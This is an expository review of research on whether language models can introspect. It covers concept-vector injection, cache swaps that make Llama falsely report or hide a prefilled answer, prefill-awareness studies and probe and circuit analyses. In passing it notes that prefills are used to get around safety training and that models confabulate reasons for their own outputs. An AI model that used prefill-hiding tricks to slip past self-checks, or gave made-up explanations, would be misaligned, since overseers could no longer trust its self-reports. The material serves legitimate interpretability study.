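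To check whether the injection had simply garbled the sentence, Lindsey also measured how often the model could still repeat it word for word. In another control, he injected the same vector after the prefilled word, at the tokens of "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", and this did not have a similar effect. For the model to accept the word, the concept of bread therefore has to be active before the prefilled reply, not only when the question is asked.

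### Just past halfway

The injection worked best slightly more than halfway up the network. Under the layer-order rule, later tokens could read the change only from about that layer upward, so the model needed the upper part of the network both to find the change and to turn it into a yes-or-no answer.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the same vectors worked best at a different layer. He injected a concept at the tokens of a sentence, asked the model what word it thought about, and let it answer freely. Opus 4.1 was best at naming the concept when he injected it about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Injection at that layer did not make the model accept a prefilled word. If the model checked a prefilled word simply by answering the original question again, the layer that best changed its answer should also have changed whether it accepted the word. Lindsey concludes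 that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. This is reasonable, although vectors taken from different layers may not represent quite the same thing.

Lindsey suggests that some attention heads do the checking. In such a head, the query would represent the word in the reply, and the key would represent what the earlier activations had made likely. A good match would mean that the word was expected. This check would be useful in ordinary text prediction, because how predictable the recent text was helps predict what comes next. It could also help chat models resist prefills, which people often use to get around safety training. But he didn't look for these heads, so the mechanism is still a guess.

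Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. Lindsey compared the models by each one's largest reduction across all the layers and strengths tested. With only 50 trials per combination, the largest of many results will often be above zero by chance, so the small effects in the other models are weaker evidence than the large ones in the two Opus models. The models also differed in many ways besides capability, including how Anthropic had trained them to talk about themselves.

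### Invented reasons

When Opus 4.1 accepted a word after an injection, it could also explain why the word had come to mind. Lindsey shows two such replies. In one, the explanation was plausible, and the model gave it with confidence. In the other, where the word was "bread", the explanation was so strange that the model withdrew it partway through. (Lindsey still counted this as accepting the word, because the model had first claimed that it meant it.)

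Neither explanation can be right, because the experimenter chose the word at random, put it in the reply, and injected a vector to put the concept in the activations. Whether the model accepted the word depended on a stored state, but the model confabulated its reason for accepting it, much as people in studies of "choice blindness" defend choices they never made.

In a reply such as "Yes, I meant to say that, because the painting made me think of a kitchen", the claim about intention would depend on the model's earlier state, but the reason would be made up, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the wording. So evidence that a model can tell whether it meant to say something is not evidence that it knows why.

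### Did the sentence just seem to be about bread?

In a LessWrong discussion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, one commenter offered a more mundane explanation of the result. Activating something related to bread may make the model less confident that the original sentence was unrelated to bread. When Lindsey asks whether it meant to say "bread", the model would then look back at the sentence, find a connection and answer yes, without needing a record of what it had been about to say.

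The repetition check doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy a sentence about a painting perfectly while its higher layers also represent the sentence as related to bread. Neither does the control with the later injection, because that vector was never applied to the sentence. The difference in best layers is some evidence against a simple version of the explanation, in which the model just answers the first question again, but the model could still look back at the sentence in some other way.

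Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between recomputing from the raw text and reading a finished intention. For example, the model could attend to a half-processed version of the sentence. The experiment shows that the model uses something beyond the words, but it doesn't show how close that is to a stored decision to say a particular word.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a philosophical essay, explains why this is hard to settle. If someone trains an animal to call out when it sees red, the animal could be responding to the red apple or to its own experience of red, and its behavior may look the same in both cases. Similarly, a model may respond to what its stored state represents (a sentence connected with bread) without representing that state as its own. The essay also questions why such a process must be about the model rather than about whoever wrote the text. One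 could test this by showing a model a conversation between two other speakers, injecting the concept in the same way, and asking whether one of them meant to say "bread". If the model were as easy to fool about that speaker as about itself, it would probably be using a general method for judging whether a remark fits its context.

### Swapping the question after the answer

For the second experiment, in *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) took cache entries from one ordinary prompt and put them into another, rather than using artificial concept vectors. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model in the earlier examples, that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer a question, examine its answer for signs of prefilling, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

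The questions came in eight pairs, covering subjects such as sports, philosophers and inventions. In each pair, one question left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and the other specified a topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." The questions in a pair had the same number of tokens, so each cached key and value from one could replace its counterpart from the other.

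A model may have an earlier intention to consult even when the question is open. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open question, the chat model returned to the same topic far more often than the version without chat training did. They take this to mean that the chat model has largely settled on a topic before it writes its first word.

They then tried to make Llama report a prefill when there was none. Suppose Llama answers the open question by writing about pizza and correctly reports that nothing was prefilled. In another run, the researchers let it answer in the same way but replaced the keys and values at the tokens of the user's question with those from "Describe haggis". They could do this after the answer was complete, so the answer was still about pizza and its own cache entries were unchanged. But later tokens that attended to the question now used the keys and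 values from the haggis prompt, and Llama reported that its answer had been prefilled.

The researchers started Llama's answer to the open question with "Haggis is" and let it continue. With no other change, Llama reported the prefill. To hide it, they replaced the question's stored entries with those from "Describe haggis", so that the stored question matched the prefilled topic. Llama then reported that nobody had prefilled its answer.

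| What the conversation contains | What the question's cache entries come from | Llama's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, Llama's own answer about pizza | The open question | Not prefilled |
| Open question, Llama's own answer about pizza | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled |
| Open question, answer starting with a prefilled "Haggis is" | The open question | Prefilled |
| Open question, answer starting with a prefilled "Haggis is" | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled |

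The researchers produced false alarms in all eight subjects, but they counted a subject as a success if the replacement worked "at some patching time". Making the replacement at the first token of the answer worked in only five of the eight. This conflicts with the paper's statement elsewhere that any starting point between the first token and the self-analysis gives the same result. An early replacement may fail more often because Llama then writes the rest of its answer with haggis in the stored question, which could leave less of a mismatch to find.

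The test of hiding a prefill covered only the five subjects where a short prefill reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Llama's probability for the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. It fell to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 for chemical elements, where the prefill was about mercury. These changes are large, but five or eight prompts are very few.

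The reasons Llama gives for its verdicts may not be what produced them. In one example without any replacement, the researchers prefilled an answer about the color blue. Llama correctly said "prefilled", and explained that its first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had told it to look for changes in style, which gave it a ready-made reason. The cache experiments suggest that a mismatch between the question and the answer's topic can decide the verdict even when the style stays the same. Llama's remark about poetry may therefore be accurate but have had little to do with the verdict.

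### A comparison made on demand

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models react to their own writing without being asked about it. They measured the entropy of each next-token prediction,

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and higher if it spreads the probability over many. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. Five chat models each read answers that all five had written to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Llama without chat training showed almost no difference.

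This amounts to an implicit recognition of its own text, and part of it seems to come from the network's representation of surprise, which is how unlikely the latest token was given its previous prediction. Pushing Llama's activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of its next prediction, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. A model's own text is mostly unsurprising to it, which helps keep its entropy low.

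The timing of the replacement is evidence that Llama doesn't use the same surprise signal when it judges whether someone prefilled its answer. When Llama freely writes about pizza, it computes the cache entries for its answer while the stored question is still the open question, so any surprise recorded in those entries reflects that question. Replacing the question afterwards changes the verdict, so the verdict can't simply repeat what the entries recorded. Llama must compare the question with the answer after the replacement, when it is about to give its verdict.

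The researchers tested this more directly by splitting the replacement's effect into two parts. At each layer, they computed the difference between what attention retrieved from the original question and from the replacement. When they added back only the part of this difference that lay along the directions representing entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed as it had been without the replacement. Adding back only the rest produced the full effect. So the explicit verdict uses a different mechanism from the implicit recognition, at least as far as these directions capture that recognition.

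Llama seems to make a new judgment from stored material about whether it meant what it wrote, when the instructions call for one, rather than look up a judgment it had already stored. An explanation could work the same way. Its accuracy would then depend on both what the cache holds and how well later passes interpret it.

### Stored intention or reread question?

The verdict changed after the replacement, even though the answer's text stayed the same. At least some of a model's reports about its earlier answers therefore depend on stored states as well as on the text of those answers. Lindsey's experiment, which kept the wording of the entire conversation fixed, supports the same conclusion.

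But the cache entries that Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced were the network's encoding of the question. For any later token, replacing them is much like editing the question to read "Describe haggis". A stranger who read that question followed by an answer about pizza would also suspect that something was wrong, without knowing anything about the model's intentions. Llama may have detected the mismatch in the same way, by rereading the question.

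A better test would keep the question the same and change only the topic the model had settled on, such as from pizza to sushi. Researchers would have to plant the new topic, as Lindsey planted bread, because running the same text twice gives the same states apart from rounding errors. They would have to plant it only at the position where the network predicts the reply, since a vector placed on the question could again change how the question reads. Neither experiment altered that position alone.

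Even a clean result would concern only an intended word or topic. A model could know that it was going to say "February" without knowing that it had added 8 and 6 to get there. Knowing what it was going to say might help a model notice that the sampler had picked the less likely of two answers, like the B in the earlier example. But nobody has tested whether a model can do this with answers it sampled itself, and two plausible answers would be much harder to tell apart than a painting and bread.

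The experiments also have other limits. Lindsey used one wording for the task, and his injections create states that never occur in normal use. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that their prompts were simple and that their models were well behind the best available (Llama 3.1 dates from 2024). They also didn't test long agent tasks, in which a model's own text alternates with files, search results and the output of other programs.

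### What newer models do with prefilled text

No one appears to have published a repeat of Lindsey's prefill injection on models released in 2026. Singh and colleagues list several follow-ups to his work, but these use a different test, in which the model has to notice the injected concept. Other studies from 2026 test whether models recognize prefilled text, but without changing any stored state.

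The closest of them is *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* by Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), who put Lindsey's question, word for word, to ten open models after using prefills to get them to comply with harmful requests. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still said they had meant the response 25.3% of the time on average. When they disowned a response, they mostly cited safety or their rules about refusing, so they may have been judging its content without remembering any earlier intention. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. Three of the Qwen models that often disowned a prefilled response almost never said yes when asked whether anyone had tampered with it.

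In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided harmful content by asking models about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They inserted text that argued against the model's usual choice. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. It often returned to its usual choice without identifying the insertion. In a separate test with altered conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 did best. For a pair of turns, one original and one replaced, comparing its ratings would identify the replaced one about 80% of the time.

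These models are newer and more capable than Llama 3.1, but their success could come from cues in the text. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often after another model had rephrased it, which suggests that style is a major clue. In one test, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had left in the messages by mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't identify the mechanism. Replacing cache entries in these models, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did in Llama, could show whether stored states also contribute.

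Models also rarely mention a prefill unless someone asks. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a single word in the output of 19 models and let them continue. The next predictions became more uncertain in all 19, so the change had some effect inside every model. Yet the share of replies that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46% depending on the model, and the models with the strongest internal reaction were not the ones that mentioned it most. Almost no reply said that someone had replaced a word. Some replies called the odd word a typo, some blamed the user's question, and some presented it as the model's own playful choice.

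## Whether models notice states planted in the earlier conversation

In the "bread" experiment, Lindsey asked a model whether it had meant to say a word. In a better-known experiment from the same paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms. But he kept adding the concept's vector while the model answered, so the model could have been reacting to a disturbance in the passes that wrote its answer, rather than in the earlier passes that a user wants to know about when asking "why?"

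### An injection that ends before the question

*Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, removes this problem. It extends the "cat" experiment that Pearson-Vogel published as vgel, and mainly uses the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. In the first turn, the researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts into its activations, and they write the model's reply in advance. They again inject a concept, such as love or bread, in layers 21 to 42, but only while the network computes the cache for this turn. In the second turn, they ask, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" They supply the first words of the answer, "The answer is", and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

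The control runs use the same text but have no injection, so someone with only the transcript could do no better than guess whether there was one. The model writes nothing during the injection, so it can't notice anything strange in its own words. Any difference in its answer must come through the keys and values of the first turn.

With this prompt alone, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, averaged over nine concepts. The researchers then added a document to the first turn containing Janus's argument from the number of routes and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document was present in both conditions, so it did not indicate whether a concept had been injected.

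Even with the probability of "yes" at 39.9%, the model was still more likely to answer "no" on average. The signal was much stronger in the layers before the output. The researchers read token probabilities off each layer, as vgel had done, and saw the two conditions begin to separate around layer 48. The gap was largest at about layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The final layers therefore seem to lower the probability of "yes" after earlier layers have raised it.

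The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of instructions and documents, and scored each by averaging the probability of "yes" after an injection with the probability of "no" without one, so guessing scores 50%. The plain prompt scored 50.1% and the version with the explanatory document scored 69.6%. The best prompt, which scored 84.0%, contained a passage of meaningless filler Latin and then the question "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" That question is easier because a model can answer it from the effect of the concept, without noticing that anyone has interfered.

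The model was also poor at identifying what the researchers had done to it. When they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights to favor a concept, it scored 84% with the explanatory document, higher than when they told it the truth.

### Identifying the concept

To test whether the cache also reveals which concept they had injected, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order and asked for a number. They scored the result by mutual information,

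MI = Σ<sub>*i,j*</sub> *P*(*i*, *j*) log<sub>2</sub> [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))],

where *i* is the injected concept and *j* the one chosen. It is zero if the choice has nothing to do with the injection, and log<sub>2</sub> 9 = 3.17 bits if the choice is always right. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits, which is as informative as narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about three.

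That figure comes from a poetic prompt about whether anything was "echoing", on which the model's yes-or-no detection was no better than chance. The prompt that produced the 39.9% gave 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 without it. All these figures were also read from layer 62, and the information, like the "yes", fades in the last layers. So the figures measure the information available in the network shortly before it answered, which is more than its answers contained.

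Results also varied greatly between concepts. With the explanatory document, the reading at layer 62 favored "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the right answer, but favored "bread" only 0.2% of the time when "bread" was right. "Programming" was also a frequent wrong choice, averaging 43% across all nine injections. "Love" is better evidence that the injected content affects the reading, because its share was 39% when the researchers had injected it and 5% on average.

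Smaller replications on two larger models gave mixed results. The table uses the same score as before, with 50% as chance.

| Model | Truthful prompt, no document | Truthful prompt with the explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document that helped both Qwen models ruined Llama's performance, because it made Llama say "yes" in 97% of the runs without an injection. In Qwen2.5-72B, other documents worked about as well as the explanatory one. Prompts that improved detection in the 32B model also tended to improve identification, but neither larger model showed a significant correlation between the two. So the document does not reveal a hidden ability in models generally. All three models did show the late fade.

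### Does injection just push models toward "yes"?

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that injecting a thought into an open model makes it more likely to say it notices one mostly because the injection makes the model less certain. If the model is normally certain of "no", losing certainty can only move it toward "yes". The post reports tests on 14 open models that compared the question about injected thoughts with factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The tests measured how far an injection moved the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no". On average across the models, the log-odds moved equally far for both kinds of question, although in some models they moved much further for one kind than the other. When the injected concept was "masquerades" and the question was about a thought of "oceans", models said "yes" about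 as readily as when the concepts matched.

The post also explains why naming the right concept is weak evidence that the model noticed the vector, if the vector is still active. A vector for oceans makes the word "oceans" more probable, so a model that has answered "yes" and must then name a concept is likely to name oceans.

This second point does not apply to *Latent Introspection*, because the researchers had removed the vector and the answer was a digit from a shuffled list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report two controls that count against the first point. Injection moved the answers to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" to the introspection question by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

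The control with obvious questions is weaker than it looks, as the post points out, because the same shift in log-odds changes a very low probability much less than one near the middle. A shift of 4 takes a probability from 12% to 88%, but it also takes one from 0.0006% to only 0.03%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that answers to questions on which the model was unsure, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

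But the post's explanation also fits poorly when the changes are measured in log-odds. The rise from 0.2% to 0.3% without the document is a shift of about 0.4, while the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% with it is a shift of about 4.4. If injection pulled every answer toward uncertainty, the more confident "no" should have moved further, but it moved about a tenth as far. This is a rough calculation from averages, but the gap is too large for the simple version of the objection to explain.

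A better solution is to ask models where a concept was injected instead of asking yes-or-no questions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed models a text with ten labeled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label or "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right token in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Still, a general tendency to answer "yes" wouldn't help a model pick the right token out of ten. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so a disturbance of that size wasn't enough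 by itself for the models to find the token.

Zou and colleagues found some of the attention heads responsible. In each model, one or two heads in a single layer help select the position. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different token, the models most often named that token instead. A separate group of 32 heads in earlier layers affects whether the model names any position at all. When the researchers returned those heads to their normal outputs, the models answered "none" more often, even though the vector was still in place. A model can therefore have the location available internally and still answer "none".

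### Knowing that something is wrong but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model claimed to detect one in any control run, but there were only 30 control runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

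Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those times it said "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models tended to guess common, concrete, pleasant words. If they had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly through a mechanism that is largely insensitive to its content, and then guess the concept.

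Lederman and Mahowald also used stricter controls for a "yes" bias than earlier studies had. In one, the model read a transcript of *another* model being asked about injected thoughts and judged whether that model had received one. The transcript contained no evidence either way, but for many injection layers the models said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, an injected Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it could feel hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald think a genuine effect remains at those layers, but a raw detection rate from a single prompt clearly overstates that effect.

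In a further experiment they stopped the injection at the end of the question, much as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did. Qwen detected the injection almost as often as before, but with the vector injected in layers 50 to 90, it mentioned the right concept far less often. Much of Qwen's apparent knowledge of the concept had therefore come from the vector still acting while it answered.

Lederman and Mahowald use this to question the 1.66-bit result. The list test shows that the concept's effects persist in the cache, but not that the model recognizes them as injected. A person who has just walked past a bakery may pick bread from a menu without having noticed the smell. In the same way, a cached trace of the concept "love" could make "love" the best-fitting item on the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the concept persists and that later processing can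 use it to answer a question.

To explain its earlier answer, it would be enough for a model to identify the content of the planted state, even if it didn't recognize where that content came from. Detecting the state without identifying its content would be nearly useless, because a model that could tell only that something unusual happened while it read the question couldn't explain why it answered as it did. If pressed, it might guess a word such as "apple".

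### Altered activations or an odd prompt?

A model can also be in an unusual state because the text is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell this apart from an injection. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

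When the only options were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, like Claude, detected real injections at rates well above their false alarm rates. But they also reported an injection when the prompt alone had created the obsession. Having only two options may have caused this, so the researchers added a third, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed close to chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B had almost never reported an injection when given two options. With three, it reported an injection or manipulated text in at most 7.7% of cases, and it did not distinguish between them.

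Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that models react to irregularity in general and don't monitor their own states. The failures are less conclusive than successes would have been. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% for Pearson-Vogel and colleagues with the document and 55% without it, so it may have failed here because of how it was prompted. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt also changes the hidden states. A model that confuses the two conditions may have access to its state and be wrong only about the cause. They have not tested their own model on this distinction.

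An explanation that gets the cause wrong is seriously flawed, though. If a user asks why an answer kept returning to bread, "because your instructions told me to" and "because something altered my activations" can't both be right, and these models could not reliably choose between them when one of the answers was visible in the prompt.

### What a probe can find and the model can't report

These tests all measure what a model says, but a model may fail to report information that its activations contain. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured the model's reports and the information in its activations separately. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies of the network from throughout its training. The model read nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", while the researchers added a vector to its activations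 at the words of one sentence. They asked which sentence had been altered and took the most probable digit from 1 to 9 as the model's answer. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

The main comparison used a vector four times as long as a typical activation, added at the bottom of the network. The probe read layer 24.

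| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the network encoded the disturbance's location almost perfectly at the position where it had to answer, but this information had no useful effect on the answer. Later training taught the model to use something like it. Comparing the early model with the probe is a little unfair, because the probe had learned from 288 labeled trials, while the model might not yet have been able to interpret the question. Rubin and colleagues also warn that the model's answer need not depend on the features the probe reads.

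The signal does not require training. In the published copy from before the first training step, the same kind of probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The researchers then built three networks with random weights and gave them only the list and some neutral text, with no question. With a vector eight times the typical length, a probe identified the sentence 31.5% of the time right after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Even with random weights, a large disturbance leaves a trace in later tokens that attend to it. The trace vanished when the researchers blocked attention to the altered sentence.

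Finding information about an earlier state in later activations is therefore very weak evidence of introspection, as was the number of possible routes. It also makes the finished model's 89.6% less impressive, since the model had to report something that was easy to extract. An intermediate result in a calculation may be much harder to extract.

The finished model's accuracy at reporting the location also depended on the layer where the researchers added the vector. When they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, although the probe still scored 83.1%. According to Rubin and colleagues, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also found, on a different task, that linear probes recovered information about an intervention when the models' verbal reports were unreliable.

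### A circuit that defaults to "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how a model gets from a disturbance to an answer. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, and asked it a yes-or-no question like Lindsey's. They then used a replacement network of interpretable features, similar to the one used to trace Haiku's addition, to see what happened after that layer.

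They found two kinds of feature. The first, which they call gates, are in layers 45 to 61 and push the model toward answering "No". Gates are most active when there is no injection, so the model denies detecting anything unless something suppresses them. The second kind, evidence carriers, are concentrated in the layers just above the injection and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Hundreds of thousands of these features exist, each sensitive to a different direction. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to general features of text, such as interjections. Each slightly suppresses the gates, and when the gates are weak enough, the model answers "Yes".

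Macar and colleagues tested this by intervening at each stage. When they returned the top gates to their uninjected activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the injected vector was still there. When they gave an uninjected model the gate activity from an injected run, it claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. Switching off the features that most directly promote "Yes" had almost no effect.

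The results also partly answer the objection about bias. If the model detected a concept only because its vector pointed toward "yes", the opposite vector should point toward "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detects well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. But one direction does account for a good part of the differences between concepts, so a bias toward "yes" may contribute.

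Training after the basic text-prediction stage shapes this circuit. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of the runs without an injection and about as often with one. The researchers also compared successive training stages of OLMo. The model still couldn't tell the two conditions apart after learning to imitate good replies, but it could after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one reply in a pair over the other. In the researchers' own training runs, the effect depended on the contrast between the two replies, since training on the preferred replies alone didn't produce it. The subject of the replies hardly mattered, and any one type of data produced some of the effect.

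This may be compatible with the OLMo base model locating the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, because that task was a choice among nine sentences, one of which was certain to be right. A yes-or-no question also requires the model to decide how much evidence justifies a "yes". Preference training may have given the models a sensible threshold for reporting a signal they could already use. The tasks and injection settings differ too much to be sure.

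The threshold seems to be set too high. At a lower injection strength, Gemma detected 10.8% of the injected concepts. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They think models learn in training to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this also suppresses true reports. They also trained a single vector to be permanently added to the network. It raised detection of concepts that weren't used in its training by about 75 percentage points, without any false alarms.

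A learned habit of denial could also explain why the "yes" in Pearson-Vogel's model fades in its last layers, but nobody has checked whether the same features are responsible. Gemma's circuit might behave differently on a stored state. Macar and colleagues traced it at a position where the injection was active, so the model did not have to retrieve anything from an earlier turn.

### Planted states and a model's own

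No model encounters injected vectors in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey thinks the most mundane explanation is that separate circuits each handle one narrow kind of report. Macar and colleagues call concept injection a highly artificial setting and leave open whether the mechanisms involved matter for other kinds of introspection.

Unlike a model's own states, a planted concept doesn't fit its context. Nothing in the conversation leads to the concept of bread, and the vector may be several times longer than a normal activation. The 14 in Llama's month calculation is a normal result in its usual place, so a mechanism that reacts to states that don't fit their context wouldn't react to it. The detection rates may therefore greatly overstate how well a model can report on its normal work. They could also understate it, because a network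 may have learned routes for putting its usual intermediate results into words, and an artificial vector may not activate those routes.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried a more natural disturbance in one exploratory experiment. They computed the cache for the first turn with a version of Qwen fine-tuned in a way that made it broadly misbehave, then had the original model continue from it. The original model's probability of reporting interference rose by only 0.8 percentage points on average, while its answers to unrelated questions with no clear answer moved by 11.9 points. The researchers do not count this as detection. Perhaps the two versions computed nearly the same thing while reading a neutral setup, leaving little to notice. But the result suggests that a model can fail to report another model's states if they are similar enough to its normal ones.

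Like the prefill experiments, these show that a stored state can change what a model later reports about itself. But to stand in for the model's own states, a planted state would have to be as ordinary as they are, like a 15 in place of Llama's 14. The model would then have no anomaly to detect and would have to read the actual number.

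## Which intermediate results a model can put into words

A model that reads the stored 14 from the August question still has to turn it into the word "fourteen". An intermediate result can have three separate properties:

- The model uses it, so changing it would change the answer.
- It is present in the stored state, so later tokens can read it.
- It is sayable, so the model can put it into words when someone asks.

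A model can use a result without storing it, as it does with the attention weights that help produce an answer. It can also store a result that it can't put into words. Early in OLMo's training, the model's activations contained information about which sentence researchers had altered, but the model couldn't identify the sentence in its output. A model can also be ready to output something it isn't using, such as the name of the language it is writing in.

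### Finding the words a model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool for finding representations that a model can readily put into words when asked, which they call verbalizable. They described the tool in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

vgel's method of reading token probabilities off the middle layers, known as the logit lens, works badly in lower layers, because the network represents the same concept differently at different depths. The new tool, the Jacobian lens, first translates a layer's vector into the format of the last layer. The translation is a matrix:

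*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = E[ ∂*h*<sub>final,*t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*,*t*</sub> ]

Here *h*<sub>*ℓ*,*t*</sub> is the residual stream vector at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t′*</sub> is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, lists how much each number in the last layer's vector changes when a number in the layer *ℓ* vector changes slightly. E is the average over positions in 1,000 short texts.

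To read a vector *h* from layer *ℓ*, they compute

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W<sub>U</sub>* norm(*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* *h*)),

where norm, multiplication by *W<sub>U</sub>* and softmax are the network's usual steps from the last layer's vector to token probabilities. The result is a ranking of the words that this vector tends to make the model say, now or later.

Averaging across texts separates directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word from directions that do so in only one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and has no effect in the other 999. The average is 0.003, so the direction barely shows up in the lens. If the push raises the score by 0.2 in every text, the average is 0.2.

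Because the average includes later positions, the lens also picks up effects that pass through the cache. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives a small example with the open model Gemma 3 4B and the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, although "spiders" makes no sense as the next word. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

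The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. In the middle layers, typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the verbalizable part of a vector as its closest approximation by a combination of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space.

### A small part with most of the effect

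To test whether the verbalizable part matters, the researchers made vectors for many concepts the way Lindsey made his vector for "bread", and split each into that part and the rest. The verbalizable part typically held only 6–7% of the variance (roughly, of the vector's squared length), so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

The researchers then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In one trial the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

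The researchers repeated these swaps with each part of the concept vectors, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the verbalizable part moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the vector and 88% for the lens's own directions. The 5% effect disappeared when they held the verbalizable part at its original value, so swapping the rest had worked only by changing the verbalizable part in later layers.

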